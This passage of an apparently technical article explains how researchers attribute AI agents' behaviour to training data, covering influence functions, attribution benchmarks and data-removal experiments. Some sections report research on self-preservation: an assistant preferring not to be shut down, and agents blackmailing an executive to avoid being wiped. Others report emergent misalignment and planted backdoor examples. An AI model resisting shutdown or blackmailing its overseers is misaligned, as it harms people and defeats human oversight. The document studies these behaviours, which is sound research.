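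Suppose a walkthrough of an obscure text adventure appears once in the Pile, at step 70,412, and a researcher compares the checkpoints from steps 70,000 and 71,000. Between those checkpoints, the model also read about 2 billion tokens of other text and probably improved in general. The researcher therefore also needs walkthroughs of similar games that the model read at other times, for a difference-in-differences estimate like the one for knowledge cutoffs.

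In an invented example, the average log probability of the walkthrough's next command might rise from −2.40 to −2.25 for the target game and from −2.42 to −2.38 for the controls. The effect is the difference between the two increases, 0.15 − 0.04 = 0.11. One document gives a very noisy estimate, so the test should average over many documents. It should also include later checkpoints, in case the gain fades with further training.

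Comparing checkpoints from before and after a text first appears in training works only for rare text. Descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma probably appear throughout a large web corpus, so no useful checkpoint comes before the first one. For common material, researchers can instead use the deduplicated Pythia models, which train for 300 billion tokens on a corpus of 207 billion and so start a second pass at about step 98,700. Comparing checkpoints on either side of that step can help show whether training on a text again changes behaviour.

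In the Pythia models, Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in training didn't affect how likely the model was to memorise it, so there is no reason to restrict the test to documents seen late in training. They also found that, in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, accuracy began to correlate with the frequency of relevant terms only after step 65,000. The correlation was largely absent in smaller models. Finding no effect of frequency in a small model or an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that larger models or later checkpoints have none.

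OLMo allows the same comparison across whole stages. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compared 25 pretraining and 12 mid-training checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B under fixed conditions. Some of its control experiments used only three checkpoints: the end of pretraining, and 5 and 50 billion tokens into mid-training. An agent study could run the same game at these three points. If cooperation appeared only at the last one, the researcher would have much less text to search. But developers usually also change the learning rate between stages, so the new text might not be the only cause.

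### How much two training runs differ

A before-and-after difference may also be specific to one training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters. Including the originals, there are ten runs per size. The random seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled into batches.

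Average accuracy was similar across runs, apart from two outliers at the largest size, but the individual answers varied a lot. By the end of training, Cohen's κ between runs was about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If a question has four equally common answers, two runs agree by chance 25 per cent of the time, and a κ of 0.5 means that they agree on

0.25 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 62.5 per cent.

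Two models trained on the same documents would therefore answer more than a third of the questions differently. If one model cooperates and another doesn't, a researcher can't attribute the difference to their training data without knowing how much cooperation varies between models that differ only in their random seed.

The ten runs also make a better exposure test possible. Van der Wal and colleagues released the shuffled data for each seed, so a researcher can find out when each run trained on a given document. Halfway through training, about five of the ten runs will have trained on it. They can be compared with the others at the same step, and because the order was random, no other systematic difference should separate the two groups. If exposure had no effect and each group had five runs, the chance that every run in one group would give the document's answer a higher probability than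 every run in the other would be 2/252, or about 0.8 per cent.

These models are too small for most agent tasks and have far fewer than the 2.8 billion parameters at which Biderman and colleagues saw an effect of frequency. They can show how much a preference for one word over another varies between runs, but not how much play in a long game would vary.

### Matches without use, and use without matches

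Even a perfect match doesn't prove that the model used the text, and Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against interpreting retrieved documents as causes of an output. In one of their examples, OLMo solves a competition problem and writes a line calculating a binomial coefficient as 210. That line appears word for word in its post-training data. The model may have recalled the line, or it may have done the arithmetic and written it in the standard notation.

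It is just as easy to make the opposite error and miss a true source, because small changes in wording defeat an exact search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed identifiers. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a renamed word. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source highly was 30 to 45 points below that of a competing method, because the renaming had broken the passages into short pieces that many documents shared. The same problem arises when an agent plays a renamed game and uses the new names in its rationale. The researcher should restore the original names before tracing the rationale, and also search for translations of it into other languages.

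The blog post *Open and Shut* points out that Ai2 used Qwen to generate some of OLMo's mathematical training data, and also used reasoning traces from GPT-4. Neither Qwen nor GPT-4 has an open training corpus. If OLMo learned a habit from this text, researchers can find the generated examples in OLMo's corpus but can't trace where Qwen or GPT-4 got the habit.

An open-data model may also be unable to do the task. *Baba is LLM* (2025) tested OLMo models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on 14 levels of a puzzle game in which players change the rules by moving words. The models often misidentified what was on the grid and confused objects with rules. Researchers can't learn much about the influence of training text from such random-looking play. Newer OLMo models are much more capable. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B scored 80.6 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, far above OLMo 2 Instruct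 32B (4.6 per cent) and close to Qwen 3 32B (80.8 per cent). In the cooperation study by Liu, Du and colleagues, the OLMo 3 base model was also one of only two models that clearly responded to the payoffs.

It is harder to establish whether the results of a corpus search apply to closed models. If a page about the game appears many times in public web data, a commercial model probably trained on it too, because developers draw on much of the same web. Finding no such page in Dolma is weaker evidence that a commercial model never saw the material, since its developer may have also used licensed books, private records or generated text.

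An open model and a closed commercial model may behave differently even if both were exposed to the same text, because the closed model may be much larger and have different post-training. Parikh's results show that preference training can change a model's choice even when the training data doesn't mention the options. Researchers can partly test for such differences by running the same prompts on both models, with new names, changed payoffs and different histories. If the models respond alike, the explanation found in the open model becomes more plausible for the closed one, though the closed model could still have learned the behaviour from different text.

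## Attributing an action to training documents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to an agent's action. It does this by estimating how the probability of the action would have changed if the document had carried slightly more or less weight in training. A corpus search can't provide this information. It may find thousands of pages about the prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't show whether any of them affected the agent's move.

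Retraining the model without a document would directly test whether that document influenced the action, but nobody can repeat this for each of millions of documents. Researchers instead use attribution methods, which predict the effect of removing a document from gradients. A gradient measures how a quantity changes when each of the model's parameters changes slightly.

### The influence function

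Let θ be the model's parameters and L(z, θ) its loss on document z, which is low when the model predicts the text well. The model is trained to minimise J(θ), the average loss over N documents. Giving document m a small extra weight ε changes this objective to J(θ) + ε L(zₘ, θ).

1. At the minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J + ε ∇L(zₘ) = 0.
2. Changing ε moves the minimum. Differentiating the equation at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(zₘ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
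3. Solving for the movement gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ).
4. Let f be a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an action. By the chain rule, f changes at the rate

score = df/dε = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(zₘ).

This score is the document's influence on the behaviour. If it is positive, extra weight on the document strengthens the behaviour. Removing the document means setting ε to −1/N, so the predicted change in f is −score/N.

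Suppose a model has only two parameters, the behaviour's gradient is (2, 1), and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 4 and 1.

| Document | Gradient of its loss | Score | Score if H is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0) | −(2 × −4/4) = 2 | −(2 × −4) = 8 |
| B | (0, −3) | −(1 × −3/1) = 3 | −(1 × −3) = 3 |

Document A has the larger gradient, but the loss curves four times as sharply in that direction as in the direction of the other document's gradient, so a gradient of the same size moves the minimum only a quarter as far. Ignoring curvature therefore reverses the ranking of the two documents.

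Some of the assumptions behind this formula do not hold for language models. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many parameter settings fit the data about equally well, so H may have no inverse. The usual remedy, called damping, adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. With λ = 1, the scores in the example become 8/5 = 1.6 and 3/2 = 1.5, and document A comes first again. Researchers should therefore report the value of λ they used and check whether a different value changes the ranking.

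The Hessian is also far too large to compute. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the matrix has about 280 trillion entries. The most common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two matrices with a total of about 34 million entries.

One document rarely has a noticeable effect, so it makes sense to add up the scores of a group. If 500 of 10,000 fine-tuning examples are about sharing and their average score is 20, removing all 500 should lower f by 500 × 20 / 10,000 = 1. If f is the log-odds of cooperating, an agent that cooperated 75 per cent of the time would then cooperate about 52 per cent of the time. This prediction assumes the effects of the examples add up, which is less plausible for a large group.

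### Writing the query for an agent

The formula needs a number that varies smoothly with the parameters, and "the agent cooperated" is not one. A suitable number for an agent is

f(θ) = log P(a | h, θ) − log P(b | h, θ),

where a is the action it took, b is a named alternative and h is the history up to that decision.

1. Choose one decision and save the exact text that the model received, including the chat format. This history stays fixed.
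2. Name the alternative before computing any scores.
3. Compute f from the tokens of the two actions only.
4. Swap the labels of the actions, repeat the calculation and average the gradients. Otherwise documents that make the letter L more likely will rank highly if L happens to mean "cooperate".
5. Run a control query in the same format but without a strategic choice, and set aside documents that rank highly for both.

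Subtracting the alternative action's log-probability cancels the effect of documents that raise the log-probability of both actions equally. For example, a log of an unrelated game might teach the model to answer in the required format. If this raises the log-probabilities of cooperating and defecting by 0.5 each, the document's effect on f is zero.

The third step excludes the environment's text from the loss. The usual training loss covers a whole transcript, as if the model had produced all of it. In a text adventure with 2,000 tokens of room descriptions and 60 tokens of commands, 97 per cent of the tokens in that loss would come from the room descriptions, and the highest-ranked training documents would probably be descriptions of similar places.

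In a longer episode, the researcher must first find the step that decided the outcome. The researcher can replay the episode several times from each step, both with the agent's own action and with the alternative, and choose the step where the outcomes differ most. Suppose an agent cooperates for six rounds and defects in the seventh, after which both players defect to the end. The researcher should query the seventh round, since documents that influenced the agent's action in the eighth may be about retaliation. If no single step stands out, the researcher can sum f over several steps.

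Attribution is harder when the model writes a rationale before it acts. Once the model has written "I will defect because this is the last round", it is almost certain to defect, so attributing the move alone will mostly find documents in which people do what they have just announced. The query should therefore include the rationale as well as the move, and compare a rationale that leads to defection with one that leads to cooperation.

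Some behaviours, such as gradually misleading a business partner, have no obvious alternative action. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for such cases. The researcher samples several responses to one prompt and has a language model score how strongly each shows the behaviour. The query then gives positive weight to responses that score above the average and negative weight to those below it. The same method could score whole episodes, although a single query over many steps would be noisier.

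### The shutdown query

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) scaled the method from models with 300 million parameters to models with up to 52 billion. In one of their queries, a user tells a chat assistant that an experiment is over and asks whether it consents to being shut down, and the assistant replies that it would prefer to continue existing and learning.

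In the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings with this reply but had little to do with its subject. One was about Anglican bishops in America after the Revolution. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage came from a story in which a ship's computer named Hal seems lonely and pleads with the crew to stay. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues suggest that such role-playing comes from imitating similar behaviour in the training data rather than from sophisticated planning.

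That is a reasonable guess, but the query used the likelihood of the whole reply, not just the refusal, so a passage could rank highly just for making emotional language about survival more likely. Comparing the reply with one that consents in the same tone would have isolated the choice to refuse. The reply also came from a fine-tuned assistant, while the influence scores were for pretrained models, so no post-training document could appear in the ranking. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the pretraining corpus.

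They also found that a passage had much influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A textbook that states the recommended move first and then describes the game might therefore get a low score, even though a human reader would consider it highly relevant.

### Procedures and answers

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate reasoning from recall with this method. Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining passages, about 2.5 billion tokens, for two Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

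If a model retrieves each answer separately, different questions should depend on different passages. The factual questions mostly did. But passages that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the numbers differed. Many of the most influential passages showed how to calculate a slope in code or algebra. The answer appeared among the top 500 passages for 55 per cent of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30 per cent in the larger one. For the mathematical questions, it appeared only twice in the smaller model and never in the larger one.

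Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving answers. The correlations between questions are good evidence for this, especially because control questions with similar wording but no reasoning mostly didn't show them. The missing answers are weaker evidence, since the sample may have contained few answers. A search of part of the sample found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, though it found individual steps for 13. The sample is also a small part of the training data, so it could omit a rare but important document.

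Researchers could apply the same design to an agent by querying 20 decisions from prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs, 20 questions about published facts on the game, and 20 control decisions in the same format. If the same documents influence the decisions in all the prisoner's dilemmas but not the control decisions, the agent has probably learned a general way of playing. That would still be a learned prior, and it could come from textbooks on game theory.

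### Concepts instead of single outputs

A query based on one output tends to find documents that share its wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) replaces the output with a direction inside the model that is associated with a concept. If v is that direction and a(x, θ) is the model's internal activation at one layer, the measured behaviour becomes f(θ) = v · a(x, θ). The rest of the formula stays the same.

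Researchers tested scoring training examples by concept on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four datasets, in each of which half the examples were bad, then removed the highest-scoring examples and trained it again. A language model judged how "evil" the answers were. Scoring by concept worked best on all four datasets.

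For a study of cooperation, the direction v could be the difference between the model's average activations just before cooperative moves and just before uncooperative ones. The letters that label the moves need to vary, or v may represent a letter instead of cooperation. The researcher should also add v to the activations during play and check that the agent cooperates more, since a direction can correlate with a choice without affecting it.

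Kowal and colleagues' fastest approximation measures how strongly each training example activates the concept vector v, without computing gradients. It took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for the full method. But an example can activate the concept strongly without teaching the model anything, if the model would already have written something similar.

Another approach compares training and test examples by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the change in that state that would make the response more likely. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* to search for harmful and backdoored examples that they had hidden in fine-tuning data. On all three models, at least 99 per cent of the top ten results were planted examples, while ordinary influence functions found almost none. This is an impressive search result, but planted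 examples resemble each other and the test prompts, so finding them doesn't show that the method can measure how much an ordinary document changed a behaviour.

### Comparing scores with retrained models

The standard check of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The researcher removes a random subset of the training data, retrains the model and measures f, then repeats this with many other subsets. The researcher predicts the effect of each removal by adding up the scores of the removed documents. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. For example, if the predicted ranks of five retrained models are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and their actual ranks are 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the LDS is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8.

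Quirke and colleagues ran this check on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the correlation over 50 test passages. Assuming roughly normal results, the last column below converts each correlation into the share of pairs of retrained models that the method would rank correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Pairs in the right order |
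|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 | 94% |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | 63% |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.257 | 59% |
| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 56% |

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, as did Ruis and colleagues. Its low score here is a reason not to trust the rank it gives any single document, but it doesn't refute either group's findings, which rest on patterns across many passages in much larger models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, had already found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blamed errors in approximating the Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have converged, and the fact that a change in parameters need not change behaviour. However, Ruis and colleagues report that removing high-scoring fine-tuning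 examples lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy significantly more than removing random ones.

MAGIC's near-perfect score comes from a short fine-tuning run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on models that learned arithmetic from scratch. Over the full 30,518 training steps of an 86-million-parameter model, the calculation overflowed for 44.7 per cent of the training passages. Limiting the size of the gradients fixed the overflow, but the LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. Each figure comes from 12 retrained models, so together they are compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.6. In a larger model, the LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99 over windows of 100 steps.

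In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found two reasons why attribution scores become inaccurate over a long training run. First, most formulas assume a simpler optimiser than AdamW, which developers generally use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining from 0.33 to 0.67 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters at a low learning rate, and from 0.16 to 0.28 at a higher one. Second, the remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the document. Scores are therefore likely to be least reliable for documents from early in pretraining, and many claims about an action's origin point to those documents.

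### Single documents and kinds of documents

Lee and colleagues also compared runs that differed only in random seed, batch size or optimiser. The rankings of individual passages were almost uncorrelated between runs (−0.01 to 0.09), but the same kinds of passage ranked highly. An agent study should therefore make claims about kinds of documents, such as game theory textbooks or negotiation transcripts, and use single documents only as illustrations.

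Looking only at the top of the ranking can mislead. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, worked examples and basic arithmetic facts were over twice as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of passages as in the whole training set, but they were equally over-represented among the most harmful 5 per cent. To find out which kinds of passage helped overall, the researchers deleted each kind in turn and continued training. Without worked examples, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without basic facts, it solved 126.

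The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the layout as well as the arithmetic. In an agent study, documents that look like the prompt could also rank highly because of their format.

### When removing the top documents changes little

The most direct way to use a score is to change a document's weight and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked the fine-tuning examples of four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters by score and selected the top and bottom 2.5 per cent. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had unstable effects, sometimes the opposite of those predicted.

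Replacing the responses in the same examples worked much better. The model abstained more when the new responses declined to answer and less when they answered. Both effects were larger than when responses were replaced in randomly chosen examples. The scores were useful for choosing which examples to edit to change the model's behaviour, but that is not evidence that the original examples had caused that behaviour.

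Removing training examples did work for Kowal and colleagues, probably because half of each dataset consisted of examples that caused the behaviour. In an ordinary fine-tuning set, thousands of examples may each affect abstention slightly, and removing a few leaves most of them in place. Cooperation in a familiar game could easily also come from many examples that each contribute a little.

Removing documents can also delay a behaviour without preventing it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced parts of small Pythia models that copy repeated patterns from the prompt. Removing up to 10 per cent of the training passages, chosen by influence, delayed the development of these parts, while random removal had little effect. But by the end of training, the models copied about as well with or without the removed passages. A researcher who compared only early checkpoints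 would have concluded that the passages were necessary.

Agreement between attribution methods is limited evidence that a document influenced an action. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods based on gradients, internal states, text embeddings and shared words generally produced different rankings. Where they agreed, the agreement seemed to come partly from shared wording or prompt format, so a document that several methods rank highly may just look like the query.

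### Software and cost

Bergson, one of two open-source libraries that cover most of these methods, includes all four in the table above. It also supports the retraining check and queries built from scored responses. Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC and SOURCE need intermediate checkpoints, so with open-weight models such as Llama and Qwen, they work only for fine-tuning that the researcher does. For an open-data model, TrackStar is Bergson's most practical method for searching a large corpus, but it is the least accurate of the four.

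The other library, presented in *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), records gradients while an existing training program runs. It works with programs such as those for reinforcement learning and for training OLMo, and it includes Deng and colleagues' correction for AdamW. In its developers' tests, it was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competitor and handled models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs.

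Those speed tests covered 512 passages of 512 tokens. OLMo 3's pretraining mix has about 22 million times as many tokens, and Ruis and colleagues estimate that ranking a full pretraining set for one query takes about as much computation as pretraining. Most studies will therefore need to choose candidate documents first, by text search or by tracing verbatim matches. Scoring a random sample of other documents as well shows whether the candidates score higher, and whether the search missed influential documents with different wording.

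### Attribution for agents

The names used in this field are confusing because "trajectory" has two meanings. Deng and colleagues use "trajectory-based attribution" for methods in which the trajectory is the model's training run, as do Lee and colleagues. In research on agents, a trajectory is usually an episode. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) uses "agentic attribution" for tracing an action to earlier observations and actions in the same episode. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) and *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) also trace behaviour to parts of the episode. These methods can trace an agent's defection to its partner's message in round three, but not to the training documents that made it respond to such messages by defecting.

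No published study seems to attribute an agent's actions in a real multi-step task to training documents. Existing work attributes single answers, arithmetic, general traits or planted responses.

The nearest case is *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026), which tests attribution in reinforcement learning. The researcher gave a small Qwen model ten examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the made-up reply "QZXBT", then strengthened the habit by rewarding some of the responses that contained the reply. The task was to find those rewarded responses among all the responses from training. There was a real cause to find, because in a closely matched earlier setup, retraining without the rewarded responses had reduced the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing random responses had no effect.

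The attribution methods found rewarded responses at over four times the chance rate, but ranking training steps by the size of their gradient, with no information about the behaviour, did about as well. The rewards had created larger gradients in those steps, so the methods had found when the model was learning, not which responses taught it the habit. When Nautiyal compared individual responses and controlled for their fluency, the results varied between runs.

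One result was the same in all three runs. The gradient of the QZXBT tokens had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.30 with a query built from where the reply occurred in the model's own responses. When Nautiyal instead put the reply at the start of an artificial response, the similarity was near zero or negative. An agent query should therefore use a decision from a real episode, with its full history, instead of a summary written for the purpose. The analysis should also cover several training runs and include gradient size as a baseline.

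A small first study of a real agent could avoid most of these problems. A researcher could fine-tune a base model that responds to payoffs, such as OLMo 3, for about 100 steps on a mixture of game transcripts, negotiation advice and unrelated text. They could then use MAGIC to score each example's influence on one decision in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and retrain the model a few dozen times to test whether the scores predict how the agent plays.

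## Changing the training data to test a claimed origin

Influence scores predict how a behaviour would change if a document were removed from the training data. A researcher can also make such a change and measure the result by training one model on a dataset D and another on D′, which differs from D only in one kind of document, then running both through the same agent test. Comparing P(a | c, D) with P(a | c, D′), the probabilities that each model takes action a in context c, directly tests a claim about the behaviour's origin.

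| Change to the data | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the suspected documents | Does the behaviour depend on them? |
| Add new documents | Can text of this kind change the behaviour? |
| Replace documents with versions that carry a different message | Does the message matter, or only the topic and style? |

Removing documents from the training data usually requires pretraining a model again, whereas anyone with a finished base model can train it further on added text. Most studies therefore add documents, but it's easy to read their results as if they had removed some.

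### The blackmail test

In 2025, Anthropic published tests in which an agent in a simulated company can protect itself or its assigned goal by doing something seriously wrong. In the best-known test, the agent handles the company's email and has a goal such as serving American interests. The emails show that the company is about to wipe the agent and that Kyle, who is in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle cancelled the wipe. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him up to 96 per cent of the time, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

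In a longer technical account, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, consider three explanations:

1. Training for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour accidentally encouraged blackmail.
2. The behaviour spread from other parts of post-training, such as training for capabilities.
3. Safety training had a gap. It was almost all chat without tools, so an agent with an email account fell back on what pretraining had led it to expect of an AI.

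They conclude that the third is largely responsible. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or the corresponding base models, and Anthropic had pretrained both base models before it published the test. A model pretrained later could have been trained on the scenario and the news coverage. It might then recognise the test and behave well, or learn from the coverage that Claude is the kind of AI that blackmails people. The added documents might also work only by helping it recognise the test.

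The early pretraining date doesn't rule out every kind of exposure. Anthropic trained the finished Haiku 4.5 on artificial scenarios similar to these tests, so only experiments that start from its base model avoid that training. The models that wrote the added documents may also have been trained on text about the test, which is a reason to check whether the test appears in those documents.

### Changing what the model expects of an AI

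Synthetic document fine-tuning is further training on generated texts that resemble pretraining documents. Kutasov and colleagues first trained a base model on such texts, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chat transcripts so that it could take the test. The baseline model received only the chat fine-tuning.

The first document set was 14 million tokens of fiction. The researchers showed a pretrained model Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, and had the model write stories about an AI that follows the document. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar traps, but training on them significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests.

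For one of the larger sets, Claude listed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and divided them into several thousand subtypes. It drafted documents for each subtype, then revised them and scored them against the constitution. Training on a mixture of over 300 million tokens lowered the blackmail rate from over 60 to 25 per cent. Training on a large set with more emphasis on positive stories lowered it from 65 to 19 per cent.

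Kutasov and colleagues also changed the AI's name in a related test, where the agent has a chance to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This renaming control is unusual because the name is a cue for what the model learned in post-training. The result suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour to the name "Claude", but it doesn't show where the model's behaviour under other names came from. The researchers don't report the same name change for blackmail.

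### How well the evidence supports pretraining

Kutasov and colleagues reject the first two explanations mainly because misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had trained on no special documents. But they used environments that target harmlessness, which makes this a reasonable test of the first explanation but not of the second, that training for other purposes causes the misbehaviour. To test the second, they could run reinforcement learning on capability tasks alone and measure the blackmail rate throughout.

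The 65 per cent starting rate of blackmail is better evidence that the behaviour comes from pretraining. The models in the document experiments had been through pretraining and light fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning of their own, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary for blackmail.

This leaves the fine-tuning transcripts as a possible source, since they came from a production reinforcement learning run and may carry tendencies of the model that generated them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives some evidence for this. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on tool-use transcripts made it more likely to leak information in one of Anthropic's tests, and filtering harmful actions out of the transcripts did not meaningfully lower the rate. Blackmail stayed below 3 per cent in every model, so the evidence mainly concerns leaking. A direct check on Claude would be to write the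 email scenario as a plain document and have the base model continue it, without any chat fine-tuning.

### Was text about evil AI the source?

Anthropic made a more specific claim in a post on X, saying it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*). Euronews (2026) reported that Anthropic thought fictional stories about AI were the reason.

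The technical account more cautiously calls science fiction the "most likely" origin of the model's expectations. Kutasov and colleagues don't report searching the pretraining corpus for the suspected stories, calculating influence scores for them or training a model without them. Their experiments show that changing the model's expectations changes its behaviour, but not where those expectations came from.

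A simple model shows why the added documents can't identify the source. Suppose the log-odds of blackmail are

u + v − w,

where v is the contribution of text about evil AI, u is the contribution of everything else, and w is the effect of the added documents. A blackmail rate of 65 per cent gives log-odds of 0.62, and a rate of 19 per cent gives −1.45. So u + v = 0.62 and w = 2.07. These results are equally compatible with v = 0.62 and with v = 0. Only an experiment that changes the suspected text can tell how large v is.

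Other results from the same work make the inference look even less safe. Training on just 3 million tokens of chats in which Claude advises users facing an ethical dilemma lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 per cent to around 1 per cent. Nobody suggests that Claude had learned blackmail from chats in which an AI gives users bad advice, but that would follow if a remedy's success showed that its opposite was the cause. Good examples can teach a model what to do in a situation that its earlier training had left open, whatever it would otherwise have done.

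Pretraining data also contains plenty of blackmail that has nothing to do with AI. The scenario gives a threatened character somebody else's secret, a setup that often leads to blackmail in thrillers. An easy first test is to rewrite the scenario so that the emails reach a human employee who is about to lose their job, then have the base model continue both versions. If the human blackmails Kyle as often as the AI does, beliefs specific to AI probably aren't needed to explain the behaviour. If only the AI does it, text about AI becomes a more plausible source, though the corpus would still need testing.

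### Pretraining with AI text removed

Self-fulfilling misalignment is the idea that models learn from depictions of misbehaving AI that AIs misbehave, and then act accordingly. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses it as a risk for agents. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*, by removing text about AI from the training data.

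One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. One model had ordinary data, and another had data with most discussion of AI removed. The other two had the ordinary data plus generated documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. The AIs choose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. Training each model took about 20,000 GPU hours and cost roughly $35,000.

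The test used 4,174 single-turn questions instead of agent tasks, since the models were too weak for tool use or long tasks. Each question describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers one aligned and one misaligned action. The generated documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. The last column is for the covered questions after post-training, with a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

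| Training data | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing AI text lowered the misaligned share by 14 points on the covered questions and 18 on the held-out ones. This supports the idea that text about AI matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of stories about evil AI. The filter flagged documents for terms as different as "HAL 9000" and "large language models", and removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining data. Much of the removed text was neutral writing about software, science or the military.

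Tice and colleagues replaced the removed documents by repeating others from the corpus. They did not train a comparison model with a random 9.3 per cent removed instead, so the repetition could have contributed to the difference. They also trained each model only once, so their standard errors cover variation between eight versions of the prompt but not between training runs.

A preference for one answer position may also have contributed. A model that always picks the first option scores 50 per cent when the researchers average over both orders, and the model with ordinary data had the strongest position bias. For most prompts, the share of first-option answers was between 40 and 60 per cent. If a fifth of the ordinary-data model's answers depended only on position, enough for a 60–40 split, and the rest matched the filtered model's score of 31 per cent, it would score 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 31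 ≈ 35 per cent. Position bias of that size would explain about 4 of the 14 points.

The model with almost no AI text still chose the misaligned action 31 per cent of the time, so other text or guessing must account for some of these choices. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised the share of misaligned choices by only 6 points at first, and after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, researchers can't tell from a document's tone whether it will make the finished model more or less misaligned.

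The effect also depends on when the text is added. In another model, the researchers added 500 million tokens about misbehaving AIs during the last billion tokens of base training, and the misaligned share rose to 73.5 per cent. Spreading eleven times as many tokens across the whole run produced only 51 per cent. Synthetic document fine-tuning also comes at the end of training, so it may exaggerate the effect the same text would have if scattered through a pretraining corpus.

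### Controls for added documents

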